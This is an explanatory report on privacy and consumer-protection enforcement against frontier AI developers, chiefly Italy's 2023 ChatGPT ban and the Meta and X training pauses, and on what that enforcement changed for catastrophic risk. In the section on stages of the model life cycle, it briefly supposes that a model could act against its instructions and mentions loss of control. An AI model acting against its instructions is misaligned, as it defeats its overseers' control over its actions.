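# Privacy and consumer-protection enforcement against frontier AI developers, and its effects on safety

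## What can privacy and consumer-protection authorities do to an AI developer?

Privacy law limits what organisations may do with information about people. Consumer-protection law bans businesses from deceiving their customers or needlessly harming them. Neither is specific to AI, but since 2023 authorities in Europe, Canada and the United States have used both against frontier developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI whose AI models are among the most capable of the day. The authorities act because of harm to identifiable people or consumers, for instance when a chatbot has spread falsehoods about someone or a company has used private messages without telling the people who wrote them.

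Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or comparable large-scale damage, either because somebody misuses a model or because people lose control of one. Legislators did not have this risk in mind when they wrote rules on personal data and false advertising, but laws can have effects well outside their purpose. An authority that can stop a company from processing data can sometimes stop it from training a model, and an agency that can demand internal records can read the results of safety tests. How realistic this is depends on the details of the law.

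### The GDPR

The European Union's main privacy law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, even if the company has no office there. Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and nearly anything a company does with such information counts as processing, including collecting, storing, using and deleting it. A news story that names a mayor contains personal data, and so does a forum post under a nickname if someone could trace the nickname to its owner. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the web, so they process a great deal of personal data even when they don't intend to.

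Processing is legal only if the company has a lawful basis for it. There are six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with that person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them

A developer cannot ask everyone who has appeared on a web page for consent. Developers therefore often rely on "legitimate interests" instead, although this reading of the law has been contested, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national privacy authorities, described how to check such a claim in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must name an interest that is lawful, precise and real.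 Building a chatbot can qualify, as can improving the detection of threats to a computer system. The company must also show that no less intrusive method would work, and then weigh its interest against those of the people in the data, taking into account whether they could reasonably have expected this use.

A developer that has a lawful basis must still meet other requirements. Data minimisation requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and storage limitation means that a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Both fit poorly with language models, which generally improve with more text. Data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters gets stricter protection. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate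 the items at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the stricter rules. Read literally, the ruling would cover almost any large scrape of the web, which gives an authority that wants to object ample grounds to do so.

Each country has its own data protection authority, such as Italy's Garante or Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The authority can demand information, audit a company and inspect its premises and computers. When it finds a violation, it can issue a reprimand, set a deadline for changes, order the company to erase data, or impose a temporary or permanent ban on processing. A ban is the most serious of these for a developer, since it can take a service offline or stop a training run. The EDPB also thinks an authority may in some cases order a company to erase the model itself, a remedy that US lawyers call model deletion.

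Authorities can also fine a developer. In the European Union, the maximum fine for breaching the basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined €2 billion, even for a first violation. The maximum is half as high for certain other failings, such as poor security or failing to do an impact assessment, which is a written study of risks to people's rights that a company must make before high-risk processing.

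Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across Europe normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment, which drafts the decision. The other national authorities have four weeks to object, and if the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the EDPB settles the matter. In an emergency, however, any authority can act on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each country can proceed alone. The date on which a company opens its European headquarters can therefore affect who may fine it, a point of dispute in Italy's case against OpenAI.

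The rules on training may soon change. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and the member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data. According to KIberblick, it would also add a provision to the GDPR that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The balancing exercise would remain, and people could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever the lawful basis. Training sets could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found some would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. The amendments are not yet law, as the European Parliament expects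 to settle its own position in February 2027 and negotiations come after that.

### Section 5 and the states

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. Much privacy enforcement there relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and its overview of its powers explains both parts of the ban (FTC, 2025).

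A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable one. A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For example, a company that keeps conversations it promised to delete has deceived its users. The FTC would have to argue unfairness if the company had made no promises but stored the conversations so carelessly that thieves could steal them. Deception is usually easier to prove because investigators can compare a company's words with its conduct, whereas an unfairness case requires them to weigh the practice's harms against its benefits.

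The FTC has strong investigative powers. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena for documents or testimony but can also require written answers to questions. If the company refuses, the FTC can go to court. In July 2023, the agency used such a demand to ask OpenAI how it trained its models, how it judged their risks, what it did with people's personal information, and how long it kept that information, according to Akin's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), a law firm's summary of press reports. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing, and publish parts of what it learns.

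The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for an ordinary first violation of Section 5. It must show that the company breached an existing order against it, knowingly broke a specific FTC rule, or used a practice it knew the Commission had already condemned in a litigated case. This is why consent orders matter so much. In a consent order, the company settles without admitting liability and accepts obligations that bind it for years, and each later breach can lead to a civil penalty.

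The FTC can also use a less familiar power to ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that "is about to violate" the law, so in theory it could act before a model is released. It would still have to persuade a judge that the release would be unfair or deceptive, and showing that the model is dangerous would not be enough by itself.

The agency's reading of Section 5 also changes with its leadership. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a retreat from the idea that an AI tool can be unlawful merely because customers might misuse it. In December 2025 the Commission set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly for this reason and partly because the government's AI Action Plan had directed it to revisit orders that unduly burden innovation. The Commission still pursues false claims about what AI products do. This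 approach is unhelpful for catastrophic misuse, where the worry is that a customer will misuse a capable tool that works as advertised.

State attorneys general are less exposed to such swings in Washington. They are the states' chief legal officers, and they enforce state statutes that resemble Section 5 in banning unfair or deceptive practices. The details of these statutes vary, but many allow civil penalties for a first violation. Attorneys general also often investigate together, so a company can face dozens of them at once.

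### Where the law meets the life of a model

Regulators can intervene at different stages in the development and use of an AI model. The table lists these stages, from raw data to daily use, and gives a rough judgement of how far each body of law can reach.

| Stage | What the company does | GDPR | Section 5 and state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Copies web pages, licenses data, gathers users' conversations | Strong: lawful basis, minimisation, erasure | False promises about the source or use of data |
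| Pre-training | Trains the model on vast amounts of text, the first and largest stage of training | Strong, as long as the text contains personal data | Mostly indirect, through promises about data |
| Fine-tuning | Trains it further on chosen examples to shape its behaviour | Strong for users' conversations, weak for invented examples | Hidden steering of answers, false claims about behaviour |
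| Pre-release testing | Looks for faults and dangerous abilities | Weak: impact assessments look at other risks | Demands for test records, false claims about tests |
| Internal use | Lets staff use the model for code and research, often before the public can | Weak and unsettled | Weak: usually no consumer is involved |
| Release | Offers the model to the public or to other businesses | Strong within the EU | Strong: advertising, injury to users |
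| Monitoring | Watches for abuse and faults, often by keeping logs | Strong: limits on storage and use | Promises about logs, injury to users |

Privacy and consumer-protection law are both weakest when a developer is testing a model or using it internally. This is unfortunate because a developer would learn at these stages that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a model that acts against its instructions could first do damage then. Developers have published their own rules for these stages, called safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Neither body of law requires a company to have such a framework.

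The EDPB divides an AI model's life into two phases, development (all stages before deployment) and deployment (everything relating to use). A company that runs an unreleased model on its own code for three months does not clearly belong to either phase. Whether the GDPR applies here depends on whether the trained model itself contains personal data, which the EDPB says varies by model. Training can leave traces of personal data in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and researchers have extracted such data from some models. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

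Running a model that is not anonymous can involve processing personal data, even inside the company, so a broad processing ban could halt safety tests along with sales. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation itself, only to new personal data that people feed into it. How dangerous the model is does not matter in either case.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers to serve undisclosed objectives. This concerns a central part of development, how developers fine-tune models to behave. But DiResta points out that a company can reduce its legal risk by disclosing those objectives clearly and prominently. It could therefore satisfy the FTC with a notice, without changing the training.

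### Four tests for an enforcement action

Fines and press releases are easy to count but provide little information about safety. Finding out whether an action affected catastrophic risk requires answering four questions.

1. **Did the company's conduct change?** A fine that a company pays, or gets a court to annul, may leave everything else as it was. A promise to improve is not yet a change either.
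2. **Was the legal action the cause?** Companies under investigation also respond to the press, to private lawsuits and to their competitors. Good evidence would be an order that names the change, or a change that a company makes only in the country whose authority demanded it. If rivals who faced no investigation did the same thing in the same month, the case for causation is much weaker.
3. **Was it a product change or a development change?** A product change affects what users see or can do, such as a notice, an opt-out or an age check. A development change affects how a company trains a model, tests it, uses it internally or clears it for release. The border is a little blurry. An opt-out button is a product change, but if half of all users press it, the company has to train on different data.
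4. **Does it bear on a route to catastrophe, and in which direction?** The main routes are biological or cyber misuse, loss of control over an AI system, and competition that pushes companies to release models before they have tested them properly. The direction needs checking each time. Stricter limits on stored conversations protect users' privacy, for example, and might also make it harder to notice someone planning an attack.

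In a hypothetical case, an authority finds that a chatbot's users do not know that the company trains on their conversations. It orders the company to tell them, and the company adds a short notice with an "OK" button, like the cookie banners on European websites. The order has plainly changed the company's conduct, but the change is only to the product. The company still trains the same model on the same data and runs the same tests, and someone who wants help with a biological weapon can click "OK" and continue, so the effect on catastrophic risk is about zero.

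Suppose the authority instead forbids the company to launch its next model in the EU until it has completed an impact assessment, and the launch slips by three months. The delay is a development change because it affects when the company clears the model for release. Its cause is harder to establish. The authority probably caused the European delay if the American launch went ahead on the planned date. If the launch slipped everywhere, the model may not have been ready.

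Whether the three-month delay made anyone safer depends on what happened during it. If the model was on sale in America, a determined attacker could probably have gained access to it anyway. If the company held it back worldwide, and its testers used the time to find and fix a way of extracting instructions for a pathogen, the risk went down. But if the testers spent those months writing about web scraping while their colleagues used the finished model to build its successor, the delay did not improve safety and may have reduced testing.

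## What did Italy's suspension of ChatGPT change?

In the spring of 2023, the Garante used the strongest of these powers against OpenAI, a ban on processing. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. To return, OpenAI changed what it showed users and gave people new ways to object to training on their data. The Garante fined the company €15 million in 2024, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026 because Italy had lost the right to decide the case. The annulment covered only the decision on the fine, not the conditions the Garante set in 2023.

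### From a bug to a ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by March 2023 it had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. On 20 March a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and last four card digits. The leak lasted nine hours and may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's later decision on the fine. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day, reported the leak to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March and wrote to the affected users on 24 March. It did not notify the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press.

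This was a small leak, and the Garante itself later rated the failure to report it as a minor violation. But once the authority looked at ChatGPT, it found more to object to. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that restricted OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported, with immediate effect. The Garante gave four main reasons:

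- OpenAI had not properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no lawful basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.
- Nothing stopped young children from signing up, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum age of 13.

OpenAI had 20 days to respond. It blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

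Read literally, the order covered both the website and training on data about people in Italy. OpenAI closed the website to Italian visitors and started negotiating with the regulator. The Garante Privacy decision describes the company's compliance at length but mentions no pause in training.

OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and the service returned.

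### The nine conditions

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all the conditions. The table shows OpenAI's response to each one and classifies the result as a product change or a development change.

| Condition | What OpenAI did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice on how it uses personal data in training, for users and non-users | Published one and linked it from its privacy policy | Product |
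| 2. Let people, including non-users, object to training on data about them from third parties | Offered an online form to people in Europe | Product, with a small effect on future training data |
| 3. Let people correct false output about them, or have their data erased if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, but said it was still researching correction | Mostly product |
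| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and showed existing users a pop-up | Product |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the lawful basis for training | Named legitimate interest as the basis | Neither: a change of legal argument |
| 6. Give users an easy way to keep their conversations out of training | Linked an opt-out form from its terms, privacy policy and help pages | Product, with a small effect on training data |
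| 7. Ask users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age | Product |
| 8. Plan a real age check, to start by 30 September 2023 | Hired Yoti, an age-verification company | Product |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | Arranged a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space, without prior agreement | Neither: publicity |

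None of the nine conditions concerned how OpenAI tests its models, how its staff use them before release, or when it may launch a new one. The Garante also did not ask OpenAI to retrain or delete GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

The opt-outs came closest to changing how OpenAI develops its models. For users, the Garante mostly made an existing opt-out easier to find. Users had been able to refuse training on their conversations since the launch by writing to customer support, and OpenAI had put a form online in February 2023, before the ban. The opt-out for non-users was new, and OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that it had introduced it after the Garante intervened. When OpenAI grants an erasure request, ChatGPT stops returning the data and OpenAI filters it out of the training sets for future models.

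That changes training only slightly. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Removing people from such a collection one request at a time leaves nearly all of it in place. The Garante did not require OpenAI to try to exclude all personal information, which the company said it could not do because a model needs such information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

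The Garante may have changed OpenAI's training in less visible ways, but outsiders cannot tell how much of any further change was due to the Garante. When it set the fine, it gave OpenAI credit for measures that limited personal data during training, and OpenAI said at the hearing that the Garante's guidance had helped it improve its models from a privacy standpoint. OpenAI had reason to say this because it was asking for a smaller fine. It had also adopted several of the measures before the ban, such as skipping websites that hold large amounts of personal data. OpenAI reported that it regularly reviewed its training to reduce the use of personal data, but some of the details are redacted in the published decision.

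The evidence that the suspension caused a change is stronger for the age check. Yoti's system let users prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, and OpenAI's impact assessment describes it as being for users in Italy only. OpenAI maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required such a check and that it had complied voluntarily. It is hard to believe that the check was voluntary, because OpenAI introduced it only in the country whose regulator had demanded it.

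Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a critical commentary on the case, credits the ban for the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age check. This is mostly right, but it overlooks the earlier opt-out for users. It also argues that pressure from European regulators led OpenAI to set up a European presence. This is less convincing, since OpenAI said it was already preparing its Irish subsidiary before the leak, and incorporated it six days before the ban.

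The investigation did give the Garante a view of OpenAI's safety work. In its written defence, the company cited its filters against harmful content as protection for children, among others. At the hearing, it explained that experts had tried to get dangerous answers from GPT-4 before its release. These tests predated the ban, and the Garante did not ask for more. It was concerned with whether a 12-year-old might get an unsuitable answer, which is reasonable for a privacy authority but does not address risks such as biological weapons.

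### The fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, decided on the fine on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. The €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's revenue for 2023, had three parts:

- €9 million for poor information to users and non-users, the missing lawful basis and the missing age checks
- €5.68 million for the information campaign
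- €320,000 for failing to report the leak to the Garante

More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's mishandling of a publicity campaign. The Garante had wanted the campaign to reach people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had probably collected. OpenAI offered an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, newspaper advertisements, a web page and an educational video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not consulted it, judged the plans too weak to reach the public and refused to let its logo be used. Along with the fine, it ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

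The finding on lawful basis was narrow. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to settle on a lawful basis before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, since the company completed its first draft assessment only on 24 February 2023. It did not decide that training on personal data from the web was illegal. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had begun to apply only once Europeans discovered the service and started using it. The Garante replied that a free service offered to the whole world is also offered to Europeans.

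The Garante sent Ireland the separate question of whether legitimate interest was a sufficient legal basis for training, along with the complaint that ChatGPT makes false statements about people. So even if the fine had survived in court, it would not have settled whether OpenAI may train on the open web.

### Why the court annulled it

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine until it could rule, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, which the company did in May. The new information campaign was suspended automatically. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, and it published its reasons on 28 May. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, sets out the argument, which depends on the one-stop-shop rule and runs as follows:

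1. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so the Garante was entitled to impose the ban in 2023.
2. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's European establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante had brought its charges three weeks earlier but had not decided the case.
3. The European Data Protection Board had dealt with this situation in its *Opinion 8/2019*. If a company opens or moves its main establishment during a case, the authority must hand the case to the new lead authority. Only a final decision ends that possibility.
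4. The Garante reached its final decision in November 2024, almost nine months after the change. By then it no longer had the power to fine OpenAI.

The Garante had anticipated this objection. It argued that the opinion applied only to ongoing violations, and that completed ones stayed with the authority that had been competent at the time. For example, a company has 72 hours to report a leak, so a failure to report is complete when that time runs out, but false statements about people can continue for as long as the model produces them. The Garante therefore sent the complaint about accuracy to Ireland and kept the rest.

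The distinction between completed and continuing violations had some basis. The European task force on ChatGPT had also referred to continuing violations when it discussed transfers, in a footnote that Cross-Border Data Forum points out. The court rejected the distinction because a judge would have to examine the merits to find out whether the violations were complete, before knowing who was allowed to examine them. The court added that other European authorities had passed their own ChatGPT files to Ireland after February 2024.

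The court's rule is easier to apply, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office elsewhere before the authority finishes. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the leak. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and the company's explanation that it had planned the move earlier is plausible. The rule also puts slow authorities at a disadvantage. The Garante took 19 months from the ban to the fine, and the objection to its jurisdiction would have failed if it had finished in ten.

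The court annulled the decision in its entirety, according to WSGR, the law firm that represented OpenAI. But it examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, so it did not rule on the merits. No judge has decided whether OpenAI needed a lawful basis earlier, informed people badly or should have checked their ages.

The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not consider an appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. As of 21 November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ended with the annulment and listed no appeal. Ireland is now responsible, at least in principle, for resolving the open questions. Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, and in May PPC Land reported none from Ireland.

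### How well did the ban hold?

Because the ban began almost without warning and applied only to Italy, economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries, before and after it began, and attribute a sudden gap to the loss of ChatGPT. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if nothing else affected Italians differently from their neighbours in the same week.

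Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They measured how often these users released new versions of their software. Among Italian users who belonged to a company or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%, and then recovered. The abstract describes this as a 50% fall in output, which overstates the result because releases are rare and the broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

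The same economists replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their software. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with its mistakes, or just distracting them. These results are for the early-2023 version of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about today's far more capable models.

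*Beyond Code* (2025) reached a different result, estimating that the productivity of developers in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The paper notes that the true effect was probably larger, because the Italian group included people who had got around the block and still used ChatGPT.

The three estimates for programmers are a halving, no overall change and a fall of about 9%. They use different samples and measures, but a large and lasting disruption would probably have shown up in all of them. The effect may have been modest partly because programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

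The effects were clearer in finance. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues checked financial analysts' work with software that detects AI-written text. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. An earlier version of the research, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, a sign that investors were less well informed. Shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI also lost about 8.7% relative to others, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. That is a large loss for a four-week ban, and investors may have feared that the ban would last longer or that stricter rules would follow.

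These results suggest that many people stopped using ChatGPT, at least at work. Others looked for a way around the block. One easy way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user in Rome appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs on Google without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, searches were 52 points above this estimate on Google's relative scale, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%.

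Neither figure measures how many people got back into ChatGPT. Google's scale tracks relative interest, and people can use Tor for many other purposes. Kreitmeir and Raschky also point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, which would help explain why the block worked better in offices than at home.

This sort of leakage may be tolerable for privacy, since a ban that stops most people from typing their secrets into a chatbot achieves much of its purpose. But for catastrophic misuse, a few determined people matter more than the average user. The ban did not apply outside Italy, and even within Italy it would have done little to stop someone who wanted ChatGPT's help with a weapon and was willing to spend ten minutes setting up a VPN.

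## Have other privacy authorities stopped models from being trained or released?

Authorities in Ireland, Brazil, Italy and South Korea have stopped developers from using certain data or offering certain products, but none appears to have stopped a frontier developer from training models altogether. Each company lost one source of data or part of one market but kept building models.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
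|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Ireland | Training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU | June 2024 to May 2025 | Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, built on other data |
| Meta, Brazil | Training on posts by Brazilians | 2 July to 30 August 2024 | Llama 3.1 came out during the ban |
| X, Ireland | Training Grok on EU users' posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | Permanently | xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August 2024 |
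| DeepSeek, Italy | Processing of data about people in Italy | Since 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek kept training, and anyone could download its models |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | New downloads of the app | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Existing users kept access, and DeepSeek released an updated model in March |

### Training on social media posts

Meta trains its Llama models partly on what people post publicly on Facebook and Instagram. In spring 2024 it told European users that it would start using their posts on 26 June, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. noyb, a privacy campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to wait, and Meta agreed on 14 June without the Commission issuing an order or a fine.

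Meta sent the Commission revised plans in February 2025 and resumed training in May. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, Meta had by then notified all users in both years, given them more time to react, told them how to make old posts private, and built an objection form that worked inside the apps. It had also updated its methods for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering the model's output. After completing a training run with European data, Meta must report on how suitable these safeguards are. The Commission added that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's training, so it remains free to act later.

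Cross-Border Data Forum concludes that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. That seems to overstate how much changed. Meta had planned to train on adults' public posts without asking for consent, and it now does so. The filtering and de-identification change how a model is developed, but they affect what it remembers about individuals and probably have little effect on what it can do.

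The pause is better evidence of a regulator's influence, since Meta stopped in response to a specific request. Meta also paused in Britain, which had kept nearly the same law after leaving the EU, but announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead there. The extra eight-month delay in the EU was therefore probably due more to how the authorities handled the case than to the text of the law.

Brazil's data protection authority moved faster and issued an order. On 2 July 2024 it told Meta to stop training on Brazilians' data or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta stopped, and switched off some AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify users, make objecting easier and leave out data from people under 18. The daily fine was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so it is unlikely to be why Meta complied.

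X was the only one of these companies that an authority took to court over training. In July 2024, users noticed a setting, switched on by default, that allowed X to use their posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. In August, the Irish authority applied urgently to the High Court. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used this power in a case about AI. Within days, X promised to suspend its use of the disputed posts, and in September it made the promise permanent. That ended the case before a judge ruled on whether the training was legal.

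X's permanent promise covered only posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. xAI still released Grok-2 five days after X first made the promise, and there is no public sign that xAI had to retrain anything. In April 2025, the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for training, which suggests that the court case had not settled the matter. The inquiry does not appear to have produced a decision.

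LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, gave up more data than Meta did. In March 2025 it told the Irish authority that it wanted to start training its own models on members' data in November. After the review, it used fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, improved its measures to exclude members under 18, and filtered pages likely to contain sensitive information, such as trade union groups. LinkedIn's models are not at the frontier, but the case shows that a regulator can narrow a training set by negotiation before training starts.

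Disputes have since moved from public posts to more private data. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relies on reporting by POLITICO, X stopped training on information about third parties gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot, in November 2026 at the Irish authority's request. An agent that handles someone's email also reads messages from people who never signed up for it. In early December, the authority announced that several large technology companies had made "clear commitments" not to train on private communications in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. Private messages could be valuable for training agents to do office work, so these commitments might restrict developers more than the dispute over public posts did. But the authority did not name the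 companies, and outsiders cannot tell which of them had planned to use such data.

### The European opinion on AI models

Meta's pause also led the Irish authority to ask the European Data Protection Board to settle some general questions about AI training. The Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, which guides national authorities but does not decide any company's case. Courts can disagree with it.

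A model is anonymous if personal data is very unlikely to come out of it. To decide whether a model meets this standard, an authority would look at how the developer selected and filtered the training data, whether it used methods that limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known extraction attacks. The authority would also consider who can access the model, because a model that only employees can reach is less exposed than one with downloadable weights, which strangers can attack for as long as they like. A model could therefore be anonymous inside the company and stop being anonymous when the company releases it.

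Applied to Meta's plan, the Board's three-step test for legitimate interest works roughly like this:

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** Meta wants a chatbot that understands European languages and culture. This is lawful, and specific enough to assess.
2. **Is the processing necessary?** An authority would ask whether Meta could achieve this with fewer posts, licensed text or invented examples.
3. **Do people's rights outweigh the interest?** Someone who wrote a public post about a divorce in 2011 could hardly have expected a company to train an AI model on it. But the post was public, and Meta can reduce the intrusion.

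The third step gives a developer the most room to negotiate. The Board listed measures that can tip the balance, such as replacing names, waiting between collecting data and using it, letting people object without giving a reason, and filtering outputs. Several of Meta's changes resemble these measures. A developer can thus meet the test largely by adding safeguards to a training run it had already planned.

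The Board also considered what happens if a company trained a model unlawfully, and distinguished three situations:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority has to judge case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company deploys the model, that company must make a suitable check of how the developer obtained the data. It should notice, for example, if an authority or a court has already found a violation.
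- If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier violation does not carry over. The authority can still punish the training itself.

The last rule gives developers a way to keep a model that they trained on the wrong data. It also gives them a reason to reduce memorisation and test for data leaks. As in safety testing, people attack the model before release to see what it outputs, but here they are looking for phone numbers and medical details. A model could pass these tests and still explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Whether an authority can have an unlawfully trained model deleted is a separate question, which the Board left mostly to national authorities.

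### False statements about real people

noyb has also filed two complaints against OpenAI over what ChatGPT says about people. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have false data corrected or erased. noyb argues that these rules apply equally to a chatbot's answers.

noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT in Austria in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date only by also blocking other information about the person. noyb asked the authority to investigate, to make OpenAI disclose what data it held on the complainant, and to impose a fine.

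The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is far more serious. A man with no criminal record asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his children, which made the rest more believable. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing such statements. Such an order would require a change to how the model is developed, which almost none of Italy's demands did.

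One objection is that a language model generates its answers word by word and keeps no file on anyone, so there may be no stored falsehood to correct. The data protection authority in Hamburg took roughly this view in July 2024, arguing that language models do not store personal data and that people's rights therefore apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The European Board's opinion later that year instead left the question to be decided for each model.

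In preliminary views published in May 2024, a European task force said that OpenAI's warnings to users about mistakes were useful but did not satisfy the accuracy rule, because users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as facts. National authorities had set up the task force in April 2023, after Italy's ban, to coordinate their investigations of ChatGPT. The task force also said that "technical impossibility" does not excuse a violation, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. Taken literally, this would be drastic, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never say anything false about a person.

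noyb seems to have the better argument on the text of the law. The remedy is harder. OpenAI can train a model not to call one man a murderer, but that does little for the next person. An order to make ChatGPT accurate about everybody would amount to an order to solve hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, which developers already have strong commercial reasons to work on. If the problem shrank afterwards, it would be difficult to credit the authority.

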